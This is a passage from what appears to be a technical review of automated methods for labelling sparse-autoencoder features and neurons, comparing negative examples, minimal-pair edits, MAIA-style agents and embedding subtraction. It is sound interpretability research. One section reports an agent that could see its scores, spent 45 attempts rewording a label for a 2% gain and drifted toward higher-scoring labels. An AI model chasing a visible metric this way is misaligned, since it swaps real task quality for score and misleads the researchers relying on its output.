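| Counterfactuals | the same cat, carton removed | ruled out | ruled out | survives |

No choice of non-activating inputs can rule out the label "cat in a carton", because only an activating input, the empty carton, can refute it. A better comparison set can therefore improve a label's precision but can't be expected to improve its recall, and may lower recall if it leads the explainer to write ever more specific descriptions.

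### Current practice with text

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a typical method to label the features of a crosscoder for a small model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that reconstructs several layers of a model from one set of features. For each feature, GPT-4o received the ten tokens with the highest activations and fifteen tokens with zero activation, each with five tokens of context on either side. It then wrote a label of under 20 words, such as one about the comma after "One day". The published instructions mention only the active examples and tell GPT-4o to find the pattern in them, without telling it to compare them with the inactive ones.

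A GPT-4o judge then tested each label on ten top-activating tokens and fifteen random ones. Mean recall and mean specificity (the share of silent inputs that the judge correctly rejects, or $1-f$) were both at least 88%. About 20 of the 1,536 features are active on an average token, so $\pi$ is roughly 0.013. With $r=0.88$ and $f=0.12$, Bayes' rule gives a precision of only about 9%. This estimate is pessimistic because the scores may have been higher than 88% and some of $f$ will come from the judge's own mistakes.

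In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o 25 random examples with zero activation and 25 examples from the top tenth of the activation range. They found that this worked better than Paulo and colleagues' method of sampling from the whole range.

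Many of the resulting labels were poor. Of 16,384 features, 288 had labels with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.75, and about 7,500 scored below 0.5, which is chance level on their test. Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the labels tended to be too broad even though the prompt included examples that did not activate the feature. GPT-4o gave 17 different features the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings." Some of these problems had a cause other than the random examples. MAIRA-2 reads X-ray images as well as text, but Bouzid and colleagues showed GPT-4o only the text, which cannot explain a feature that responds to something in the image.

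### The case for showing only activating examples

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses SAE features to find differences between groups of survey answers, for example between people who had read an expert's account of inflation and people who hadn't. To label a feature, he gives the explainer the ten answers with the highest activations, with the most active tokens marked, and no answers that don't activate the feature. He traces this method to Bricken and colleagues (2023) and notes that Choi and colleagues (2024) use it and argue for it.

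There are decent reasons to leave out random silent inputs. They are weak evidence, as calculated above, and they take up space that could hold more activating inputs. They mostly guard against labels that fit random text, and Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples alone were already good at rejecting random text. Silent inputs can also be used later, to score the labels. Carlson computes a detection score for each label on held-out answers and treats a feature as well interpreted only if the score exceeds 0.75.

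A later test can reject a bad label, but it can't supply the better one that the explainer might have written if it had seen inputs that don't activate the feature. In a survey about inflation, for example, ten top-activating answers will nearly all be about prices, whatever the feature responds to. Unless the prompt mentions that the other answers are about prices too, the explainer can't tell this from those ten and could wrongly label the feature as being about prices.

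### Four comparison sets on three kinds of image

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether silent inputs improve labels in practice by comparing all four options on the same features. The images came from three collections: computer-rendered faces (SynthFace), microscope images of head and neck cancer tissue (Hancock), and satellite images of ten European countries (BigEarthNet). The features came from SAEs trained on image models, with 512 features each for the faces and satellite images and 768 for the tissue. GPT-4.1 wrote labels for all three collections. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model with public weights, wrote a second set for the faces.

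The random negatives were ordinary images with low activation. To find or generate the others, Meissen and colleagues first *steered* an image's embedding, which means moving it along the feature's direction. Let $z$ be the embedding, $v$ the direction, $a(z)$ the activation and $a^*$ the activation they wanted. The steered embedding is

$$z^* = z + \frac{v}{\|v\|^2}\,\bigl(a^* - a(z)\bigr).$$

If the activation is the inner product of $v$ and $z$, the move sets the activation to exactly $a^*$ and leaves the components of $z$ orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. The result represents a hypothetical image that matches the original except in the feature.

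The nearest-neighbour sets came from steering an activating image until the feature's activation fell into the inactive range, then retrieving the real image closest to the result. One version measured closeness by cosine similarity between embeddings, and the other by distance between the activations of all the features.

For the counterfactual set, the researchers steered the embedding of each starting image twice, once to a high activation of the feature and once to a low one. They then turned both embeddings into pictures with a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. Both images in a pair are therefore synthetic, and ideally they differ only in the feature. The researchers used an existing diffusion model for tissue images. For the other images, they trained one to reconstruct images from embeddings, which took about three and a half days on four A100 GPUs.

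To score a label, GPT-4.1 judged whether the label applied to each of up to 100 activating and 100 silent held-out images. The table gives the mean F1 in percent, where 50 is chance. This F1 appears to average the scores for the active and inactive classes, because for some individual features it is lower than both the reported precision and recall, which can't happen with an ordinary harmonic mean.

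| Comparison set | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, by feature activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest neighbours, by embedding | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |
| *Minimum detectable difference* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

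Adding random negatives helped on faces and satellite images by far more than the minimum detectable difference. On tissue, the gain was 0.6 points, below the detectable minimum of 0.9, so the study provides no good evidence that they helped there. The largest gain was Qwen's 14 points on faces. Its labels were barely better than chance without negatives, but with random negatives they scored higher than GPT-4.1's, which also used random negatives.

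The result in favour of generated counterfactuals is that they beat random negatives by 1.3 points on faces with GPT-4.1. That is about twice the minimum detectable difference, but the minimum needs some care. Meissen and colleagues repeated the scoring five times with different test images and found a standard deviation of 0.33 points. For two methods scored five times each, this gives

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times \frac{0.33}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.6.$$

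If each method is scored only once, the same calculation gives 1.3, which is the size of the gap. The calculation also leaves out variation from the choice of images shown to the explainer. With Qwen as the explainer, on the same faces, random negatives beat counterfactuals by 2.2 points. On tissue and satellite images, counterfactuals scored 7.3 and 2.1 points lower than no negatives.

The feature-by-feature results are also less favourable to counterfactuals than the average. If an F1 above 0.75 counts as a success, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 170 of the face features with counterfactuals and 176 with random negatives, but only 116 features were successes with both. Taking the better label for each feature would raise the mean F1 to 72.1, so the two methods may partly complement each other. Some of that gain, however, comes from picking the higher of two noisy scores.

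### Why counterfactuals might work only on faces

Meissen and colleagues attribute the difference between collections to the kind of concept involved. A generator can remove glasses or a hat without changing the face. But open water may fill a whole satellite image, so removing it means replacing the whole image, and it isn't clear what should go in its place.

This seems plausible, and their figures give little support to the obvious alternative, that the generator for satellite images was worse. When they embedded the generated images again, the average cosine similarity to the embedding each was meant to show was 0.84 for satellite images and 0.75 for faces. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because embeddings in one collection may be more alike than those in the other.

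The number and layout of the examples could also matter. In separate experiments, increasing the number of examples from one to 24 raised F1 on faces from 48.2 to 60.9 with GPT-4.1, a bigger effect than any choice of negatives had for that model. Showing the positives and negatives as two grids gave a score of 59.9 on faces, compared with 56.1 for separate images, but separate images scored higher on the other two collections.

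The best activating images to show also depended on the type of image. GPT-4.1 did best with strongly activating images on faces, but on tissue and satellite images it did better when the sample also included moderate activations. One tissue feature, for pale staining, may activate most strongly on empty slides, which are pale but are not what a pathologist means by pale staining.

Meissen and colleagues used the best settings from these experiments to compare types of negatives. They seem to have chosen those settings using random negatives, which would give random negatives a small advantage. Counterfactual pairs might do better if the explainer received the two images in each pair side by side.

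They also tested the two methods on directions trained to detect 14 facial attributes, whose correct names they knew. The mean F1 was 85.2 for labels written with random negatives, 87.5 for those written with counterfactuals, and 88.2 for the correct names, so counterfactuals removed most of a small difference. With random negatives, GPT-4.1 labelled the direction for dark hair "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)", which is also true of anyone with blonde hair. A counterfactual that turned the hair blonde would have refuted that label.

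### An experiment that favours nearest neighbours

In the study above, real nearest neighbours lost to random negatives in every column. Bouanani and colleagues found that nearest neighbours improved labels. (They credit the idea to an earlier method, FALCON, which mainly labelled groups of features.) Their rule for pairing an activating image $x^+$ with a silent one is

$$x^- = \underset{x \,:\, a(x) < \mu}{\arg\max}\; \langle e(x^+), e(x) \rangle,$$

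where $e$ is the CLIP embedding, $a$ is the feature's activation and $\mu$ is its mean activation over the whole collection. The rule picks the most similar image whose activation is below average. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so its mean is just above zero, and nearly all the images that qualify are silent.

The experiment tested the 200 features with the highest average activation in an SAE trained on CLIP's representations of everyday photographs. The explainers were six versions of InternVL, an open-weight vision-language model, ranging from 8 to 38 billion parameters. In one condition, the explainer received a grid of the nine top-activating images and had to name three concepts that all nine shared. In the other, it also received a grid of the nine neighbours and had to name three concepts present in every image of the first grid and absent from the second.

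With the neighbours, the explainers produced an average of 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 without them. The labels were also slightly longer, at 13.1 characters instead of 10.7. For one feature, the activating images showed women in various settings and the neighbours mostly showed men, and the explainers labelled the feature as women. With random negatives, they might have labelled it "person", although those images would have included some men.

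More varied labels aren't necessarily more accurate, since 600 different wrong labels would score even higher for variety. Bouanani and colleagues also report that the new labels were 1.0% more similar to the activating images and 0.6% less similar to the neighbours, as measured by CLIP. But the explainers had already seen those images, so this result mostly confirms that the explainers followed their instructions.

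The better evidence comes from held-out images. The researchers used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to score how well each label matched each image, then correlated those scores with the feature's activations. The neighbours raised the correlation significantly for five of the six explainers. The largest gain was over 18%, for a version with 38 billion parameters.

The researchers also tested whether the labels were useful as candidates. They added them to a large list of class names and had several automatic methods, including their own method of subtracting the neighbours' content from the embedding, choose the best label for each feature. They then generated images from each chosen label and measured how strongly the images activated the feature. Compared with the list alone, adding candidates written without neighbours raised the activation by 8.0% on average, and adding candidates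 written with neighbours raised it by 10.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having candidates written for the feature, rather than from using neighbours to write them.

The gain from neighbours was larger on photographs of skin lesions, where GPT-5.2 wrote the candidates. The correlation with activation rose by 12.7% without neighbours and by 35.4% with them. But that experiment covered only 64 features, and the standard errors were 2 to 3 points on scores of around 20.

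None of these experiments included random negatives. They compared prompts that included nearest neighbours only with prompts that showed just activating images. An appendix tests two other methods, which use non-activating images to choose a label, but those images are also nearest neighbours. The study therefore shows that nearest neighbours can be better than no negatives, but not whether random images would have done as well or better.

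### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears when the results are compared against the same baseline. With Qwen as the explainer, Meissen and colleagues also found that nearest neighbours beat using no negatives, by about six points. Nearest neighbours look bad in their results only because they also tested random negatives, which scored another eight points higher.

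With GPT-4.1 as the explainer, nearest neighbours scored 2.3 to 5.6 points below no negatives on all three collections. This conflicts with the gains from neighbours that Bouanani and colleagues report. The explainer's strength does not seem to explain the conflict, since their largest gain was for one of their largest models.

The retrieval rules are a more promising explanation. For faces with GPT-4.1, Meissen and colleagues steered each embedding to the 90th percentile of the inactive range, close to the point where the feature becomes active. They then took the nearest real image, and their published rule places no limit on that image's activation. Some of the negative images may therefore have activated the feature. If the feature represents glasses, showing glasses in both sets steers the explainer away from the correct answer. Bouanani and colleagues' rule prevents this by requiring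 below-average activation. Meissen and colleagues conclude from the poor scores that real images differing only in the target concept are rare. They may be right, but adding an activation limit and rerunning the comparison would be an easy check.

The two scores also favor different labels. Meissen and colleagues test on equal numbers of images that do and do not activate the feature, while the correlation uses a held-out collection in which images that do not activate it are presumably far more common. As a hypothetical example, suppose a feature is active on 1% of images and has two candidate labels, one broad and one narrow.

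| Label | $r$ | $f$ | F1 on a balanced set | Correlation on the whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Narrow | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The broad label scores much higher on the balanced set but lower on the whole collection, where its false positives outnumber the images that activate the feature. If nearest neighbours make labels narrower, as the longer and more varied labels suggest, they could lower the score on the balanced set while raising it on the whole collection. SigLIP's scores are graded rather than yes-or-no, so the real effect will be less clear-cut.

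Neither test was designed to reward what nearest neighbours are supposed to provide. Both draw their non-activating images from the general collection, where cat images that don't activate the feature are rare, so labelling a carton feature "cat" lowers the score only slightly. Meissen and colleagues make a related point about their own score. Let $q$ be the correct label's F1, and suppose that a share $c$ of the images that fit either the correct label or a wrong one also fit the other. If the feature's errors are independent of that overlap, the wrong label scores about $c \cdot q$. With $q=0.9$ and $c=0.8$, it scores 0.72, which a correct label would also score on a noisier feature. Scoring with hard negatives would distinguish the two cases.

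Random negatives are the safer default until someone compares them with activation-limited neighbours on the same features. They take almost no effort to collect, and showing them scored at least as well as showing no negatives in all four columns of the table. A researcher who cares about precision has to look for near misses as well, and should check that each one fails to activate the feature.

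## Editing an input to see what switches the feature off

A real image or text that doesn't activate a feature usually differs in several ways from those that do. A researcher can avoid most of the extra differences by changing one thing about an activating input and running both versions through the network. Two inputs that differ in one controlled respect are called a *minimal pair*.

### What a minimal pair shows

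Write an input as $(p, c)$, where $p$ is the property under test and $c$ is everything else about the input. The difference in activation between an activating input $(p_1, c_1)$ and an unrelated silent one $(p_0, c_0)$ is a sum:

$$a(p_1,c_1) - a(p_0,c_0) = \underbrace{a(p_1,c_1) - a(p_0,c_1)}_{\text{effect of the property}} + \underbrace{a(p_0,c_1) - a(p_0,c_0)}_{\text{effect of everything else}}$$

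When two inputs differ in a property and in other ways, comparing the feature's activations on them gives only the total effect of the differences. The inputs in a minimal pair, $x = (p_1, c_1)$ and $x' = (p_0, c_1)$, differ only in the property $p$ and share the context $c_1$, so $a(x) - a(x')$ is the effect of the property in that context. One pair is enough to establish the effect there, because a network normally computes the same activation each time it processes the same input.

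Linguists define grammatical traits with pairs of sentences, one that has the trait and one edited to remove it. Demszky, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features*, used pairs such as "chair is black" and "the chair is black" to train a language model to spot traits of Indian English. With about five pairs for each of ten traits, the model reached an average AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.842 when trained on 9,392 labelled utterances from a corpus. The full corpus did better on average on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Demszky and colleagues argue that the edited sentence is informative because it has a place where the trait could have appeared, which most sentences without the trait lack. The comparison is only an analogy for feature labelling, since their model had to recognise known traits and an explainer has to name an unknown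 feature.

This example uses the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The activations below are invented. A bold entry marks a label that the text refutes.

| Text | Activation (invented) | "the word *stop*" | "*stop* after *don't*" | "not ceasing, in any words" | "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| don't stop | 8.0 | true | true | true | true |
| won't stop | 7.1 | true | **false** | true | true |
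| please stop | 0.0 | **true** | false | false | false |
| don't halt | 0.0 | false | false | **true** | false |

The edit to "won't stop" is useful even though it doesn't switch the feature off, because it produces an activating input that the narrow label excludes.

The remaining label isn't proven, because "*stop* after any negation" also fits all four rows. Telling the two apart would take another edit, such as "never stop".

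With a better prompt, a model can sometimes find the missing condition without any edits. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* includes a puzzle whose known answer is negated language about something being stopped, prevented or halted. With the original prompt, GPT-4 answered "verbs related to cessation or stopping", which scored 0 out of 3. With a revised prompt, it answered "negative sentences using the verb 'stop' in the future or present tense", which scored 3 out of 3. This answer includes the negation but only one of the verbs. Editing the input to "don't halt" would reveal the omission, because the feature would stay active.

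### Deleting and replacing tokens

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automated edits of this kind for every neuron in a six-layer language model, starting from ten of each neuron's top-activating texts.

1. Find the *pivot* in each text, which is the token with the highest activation.
2. Discard the context before the pivot, then restore it one token at a time, working leftwards, until the activation is at least half its original value.
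3. Replace each remaining context token in turn with a padding token, a meaningless filler. If $y$ is the shortened text and $y^{(k)}$ is the same text with token $k$ replaced, the importance of token $k$ is the share of the activation lost, $1 - a(y^{(k)})/a(y)$.
4. For each important token, ask DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, for likely substitutes. Keep every new text on which the pivot retains at least half its activation.
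5. Merge the texts into a graph that lists the activating tokens and, for each, the context tokens that must come before it. Unimportant positions accept any token.

The graph replaces a written label. It predicts that the neuron will fire on a token if that token and the ones before it match a path through the graph.

For the "stop" feature, a text ending in "whatever you do, don't stop" would shrink to "don't stop". Replacing "don't" with padding would cut the activation to zero, giving "don't" an importance of 1. DistilBERT might then predict "won't" and "please" as substitutes, and the method would keep "won't" and discard "please". The procedure as published never replaces the pivot, so it wouldn't try "don't halt". This doesn't matter for the "stop" feature, because the graph lists exact tokens and couldn't represent "not ceasing, in any words". For a feature that responds to meaning,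 however, the graph includes only the activating words that happened to be pivots in the ten texts.

Foote and colleagues tested each graph on ten more of the neuron's top texts, counting the neuron as active on a token if its activation reached half its maximum. They compared the graphs with two simpler predictors. One predicts that the neuron will fire on any token that activated it in the first ten texts, whatever the context. The other also requires the previous five tokens to match. The table gives precision, recall and F1.

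| Predictor | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 / 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.75 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.68 / 0.37 |
| Token alone | 0.45 / 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.29 / 0.85 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.81 / 0.27 |
| Token with five-token context | 0.97 / 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.93 / 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.26 / 0.28 |

Identifying which context matters raised precision well above that of the token alone and lowered recall only slightly. Both measures fell in later layers, where neurons respond to more abstract patterns and need longer contexts. The precision figures are overstated because every test text came from the neuron's own top 20, which excludes false alarms on ordinary text. The table also doesn't show how much the substitutions contributed, since neither simpler predictor used the shortened texts without them.

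The method needs little compute. Processing all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on a single Tesla T4, a modest GPU, or about nine seconds per neuron.

### Putting a token into random text

Padding out the context shows whether the feature needs it. EleutherAI tested whether a token is enough to activate a feature by itself.

1. Select features for which the top 80% of activations fall on 20 or fewer distinct tokens.
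2. For each of those tokens, build two texts that combine it with 19 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.
3. Record the share of these scrambled texts on which the feature has any activation at all.

The "stop" feature would be inactive on almost all of its scrambled texts, which rules out the label "the word *stop*" without needing a language model to write or judge anything. EleutherAI sampled 1,000 features from the odd-numbered layers of GPT-2 and found that a substantial share of those in early layers did not depend on context. A list of tokens is probably an adequate label for such a feature.

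When a feature is inactive on scrambled text, the result is harder to interpret than when it is active. Such text has no "don't" before "stop", but it also has no grammar or topic, and the feature might need any of these. Inactivity shows that the token isn't sufficient, but not what else the feature needs. A less disruptive test, which puts the token into fluent text on an unrelated subject, removes some of the ambiguity.

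### Revising a label against counterexamples

In their 2023 work on GPT-2, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write the test inputs. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own label for a neuron, the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 revised the label based on the results. OpenAI reports that this raised the labels' scores.

Labels as broad as "stop" already did well on those scores, so a higher score is weak evidence that the revisions fixed broad labels in particular. OpenAI also cautions that even high-scoring labels only describe a correlation and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

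A counterexample doesn't have to be half of a minimal pair. "The bus will stop here" is enough to refute "the word *stop*" if the neuron stays silent. But it differs from "don't stop" in its subject, its length and its mood as well as in lacking a negation, so it gives little guidance on what the new label should be. GPT-4 might reasonably revise the label to "*stop* in a command", which is also wrong. An edit that changes only the negation both refutes the old label and suggests the replacement. (A later method, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, looks for close negatives among real sentences instead.)

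### Agents that request image edits

Image models can now change one property of a photograph from a written instruction. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives such models to an *agent*, a language model that chooses its own actions and receives their results. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA as a loop.

1. The agent, originally GPT-4V, receives a question such as what a given neuron responds to, along with a description of the available tools. It can retrieve the images that activate the neuron most.
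2. It writes code for an experiment. The code can have Stable Diffusion generate a new image from a prompt, or have Instruct-Pix2Pix alter an existing one.
3. The neuron's activations on those images come back to the agent.
4. The agent logs the experiment so that it stays in later prompts, then proposes another one or writes its label.

To test the carton feature, the agent could ask for two edited copies of a photograph of a cat in a carton, one with the cat removed and one with the carton removed. If only removing the carton turns the feature off, that rules out both "cat" and "cat in a carton" as descriptions of the feature.

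The main evaluation compared MAIA's labels with labels from people with the same tools and from MILAN, an older method that writes a label in one step. For each of the three labels, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. Another copy of GPT-4 then used each label to pick, from all 42 prompts, the seven most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely. A good label should produce a large gap in activation between the two groups of images. This is a weak test of precision, because the least likely images will mostly be unrelated to the neuron.

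A different test used artificial neurons whose correct labels the researchers knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's and marginally preferred them to the ones people had written. MAIA was also somewhat useful on Spawrious, a dataset of dog photographs, where it picked out neurons that indicated a breed regardless of the surroundings. A simple classifier trained on only those neurons beat one trained on all of them. These results don't isolate the effect of the image edits, since MAIA differs from MILAN in its model, its tools and its use of repeated experiments.

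*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools, describes its image edits as controlled counterfactuals, and lets the agent reuse results from earlier experiments in new code. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label SAE features, with a shortened prompt for models small enough to run locally. The prompt recommends one to three edits or new images at a time, and the agent must answer after 25 rounds.

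### Agents that test labels on text

With text, the agent can write the edits itself. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) start from an ordinary label based on top-activating texts and try to improve it.

1. The agent writes 12 texts that the label predicts will activate the feature and 12 matched controls that it predicts will not.
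2. It runs all 24 through the model and records the activations.
3. It scores the label on seven measures, which include a detection score and the size of the gap in activation between the two groups.
4. It looks at the weakest measures and writes a revised label, for up to four rounds.
5. It ranks the original label and all the revisions by their average rank across the seven measures.

The features came from SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. Each explainer competed against its own original labels.

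| Explainer | Features | Original label ranked first | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present this as a consistent improvement, but the original label was compared with up to four revisions. If five labels are equally good and their scores are independent, one of the four revisions will come first 80% of the time. The scores probably aren't independent, because the revisions resemble one another. If the revisions' scores always rose and fell together, the chance figure would drop to about 50%. The results for Gemini and Claude are therefore compatible with either a real improvement or none. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first almost twice as often as the 20% expected for one of five equally good labels. Comparing the original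 label directly with the final one would give a clearer answer.

One of their examples looks more persuasive. The original label for a feature was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", and the best revision was "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts". The agent had found that the texts needed to be in French. But all four revisions still mentioned technology, even though Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe informal French as the main thing that drives the feature. Testing the feature on an informal French sentence about cooking would show whether technology belongs in the label.

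The agent didn't settle on whether another feature represented code and equations or medical and scientific terms, so the system flagged the feature as responding to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents specifically for such neurons.

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with a fixed pipeline on the same features. They first checked 50 labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library, which works from activating examples. Nineteen failed by their criteria: seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature seemed to be about the model's next word, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

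They then gave an agent tools to address these failures. The most useful one let it test a hypothesis with four kinds of text: texts that should activate the feature, texts that shouldn't, matched pairs that differ only in the proposed element, and texts designed to disprove the hypothesis. For example, to test a feature about recorded evidence, the agent wrote sentences about music videos and found that the word "video" wasn't enough to activate it.

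The researchers scored the labels for 27 features of Gemma 2. For comparison, interpretability experts wrote their own labels after testing prompts and manipulating the features directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic labels and judged all three sets. In the table, *fuzzing* is a variant of detection in which the judge is given a text with some tokens highlighted and classifies whether those are the ones that activate the feature.

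| Source of label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent with tests | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent matched the pipeline without beating it, at a cost of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

### Are the scores or the labels to blame?

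The agent's labels may not have been better. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it forgot earlier findings over long runs and kept refining bad hypotheses when it should have started again. In several runs it reached a correct label and then replaced it with a worse one. It could also see its scores as it worked, which influenced what it did. On one feature it ran five rounds of tests and then made 45 attempts to reword the label, trying to gain 2%. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's because such labels scored higher.

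There is good evidence that the scores are also unreliable. Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%, not far above chance. Any text that contains "so far" fits both labels, so the experts' label, if applied correctly, must have at least the same recall. It also can't produce many false positives, because random texts that don't activate the feature rarely contain any of the three phrases. The judge probably failed to apply the longer label correctly.

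Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that all three methods may be close to a ceiling on the scores, because many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description. The features do seem to differ in difficulty. When one token accounted for at least half of a feature's activation, the best label averaged 91.6%, compared with 76.7% for features whose activation was spread most thinly over different tokens. But a ceiling should produce similar scores for all three methods, and the experts' detection score was more than 20 points below the others. That gap looks more like the effect of a judge that penalises qualifications. Minimal pairs add qualifications to a label, so an agent that uses the pairs well could score lower as a result.

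The agent's labels may therefore have been better than their scores, but the study doesn't establish this. Parkhamchuk and Payne found them shorter and more readable than Delphi's, but were assessing their own system. A fairer test would use matched pairs that neither system wrote and a judge that could reliably apply a label with two or three conditions.

### What a single edit leaves open

Few edits change only one thing. Changing "don't stop" to "please stop" removes a negation but also adds politeness. Deleting "don't" shortens the text and moves "stop" to an earlier position. Replacing a word can also change the number of tokens, depending on how the model splits text. Padding keeps the length the same but produces text no one would write. Position is probably a minor worry, since EleutherAI found that fewer than 0.1% of the features in any layer of GPT-2 respond to it. To check for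 other side effects, a researcher can add a control edit that has the same side effect but keeps the property being tested. For example, if "please don't stop" still activates the feature, adding politeness doesn't switch it off.

A pair also shows what happens in one context only. Foote and colleagues found a neuron that responds to a phrase in Dutch, another in English and a third in Swedish, and no edit to the Dutch phrase would reveal the other two. Repeating an edit in several contexts helps, but slowly. Suppose it silences the feature in all of $n$ randomly chosen contexts. With 95% confidence, the share of contexts in which it would fail to do so is at most

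$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which for 12 contexts is 22%. The contexts an agent writes for itself aren't random, so even this bound may be too optimistic.

An edit that leaves the feature active can also mislead. If a photograph shows two cartons, removing one may not switch the feature off, so cartons would seem not to matter even if the feature responds to them. The same thing can happen when Neuron to Graph replaces one token at a time with padding in a text that contains two negations.

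The method depends heavily on how well the model that writes the edits can produce a near miss. EleutherAI remarked in 2024 that language models were not good at consistently writing negations or texts that almost contain a concept. The models have improved a great deal since, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando still report weaker test cases for features that are abstract or depend on context. A badly chosen edit wastes a test, but a mislabelled one is worse, because if the agent treats a property as removed when it is still there, it will draw the wrong conclusion from a correct activation. Image editors and the diffusion models that generate both halves of a pair can fail in the same way.

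Some concepts have no obvious counterfactual. Demszky and colleagues could always find one because each dialect trait has a standard English equivalent. It is much less clear how to edit a chest X-ray report so that it stops being one but otherwise stays the same. A researcher can still edit parts of it, such as the anatomy or the phrasing, but if the feature depends on several parts together, no single edit will switch it off.

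Editing the input also can't show what a feature does once it is active. One feature in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study seemed to anticipate a next word related to applications. The experts labelled it that way, and their label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's label, which described the input, scored 85.5%. Delphi's label may well be a good description of what activates the feature, but to find out what the feature contributes to the output, researchers have to change the activation itself and observe the model's output. Huang and colleagues treat this as a separate test of a label, one that checks whether the neuron carries the concept to the model's later computations.

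## Subtracting what both sets share in an embedding space

A contrastive method can embed an image that activates the feature and a similar one that does not, then subtract from the first vector the part it shares with the second. The remainder should point towards whatever only the activating image contains, and the feature gets the label whose embedding best matches that remainder. This takes less computation than editing an image to remove one property, which requires a generative model and a new run of the network for every edit. Two older methods, MILAN and FALCON, discounted shared content using words instead of vectors.

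### Penalising descriptions that are common anyway

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, took the 15 images that activated a neuron most and masked everything outside the regions where it fired. Call this set of regions $E$. Their method, MILAN, looks for the description $d$ that maximises

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d),$$

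where $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe those regions with $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron at all. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the regions. The full penalty produced clumsy text, because it also discourages words like "the", so Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2. At that setting, a description that is ten times as common as its rival must be only $10^{0.2} \approx 1.6$ times as likely given the images in order to win.

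Both probabilities came from models trained on about 60,000 descriptions that people had written for 20,000 neurons. Hernandez and colleagues tested the penalty on four networks whose neurons they had held out of training. They compared MILAN's labels with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. The penalty raised the scores from 0.34 to 0.38, 0.31 to 0.37, 0.27 to 0.35, and 0.30 to 0.31. A better captioning model can also help. *DeViL* (2023) reports an average of 0.381 for ClipCap, a captioning model trained on the same descriptions, and 0.362 for MILAN. *CoSy* points out that needing this annotated dataset limits MILAN on other kinds of task.

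MILAN's penalty $p(d)$ is the same for every neuron, so it gives no evidence about a particular one. "Cat" loses as much on a neuron that responds to cartons as on one that responds to cats. The masks help more, since a mask around the carton hides most of the cat, although MILAN sometimes described the surroundings anyway (it labelled a neuron for crowds "Athletes"). The human descriptions used for scoring have the same weakness as the labels, because the people who wrote them saw only activating regions. A label that repeats their mistake therefore scores well.

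### Deleting words that also fit silent images

FALCON does use silent images. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, describe a procedure with five steps.

1. Crop each strongly activating image to the region that drives the feature.
2. Use CLIP to find the five best-matching captions for each crop in LAION-400M, a very large collection of image captions.
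3. Score every word in those captions. A word's score for one image is the highest similarity of any caption containing it, or zero if none does, and its overall score is the average across images. Keep the words that score above 0.08.
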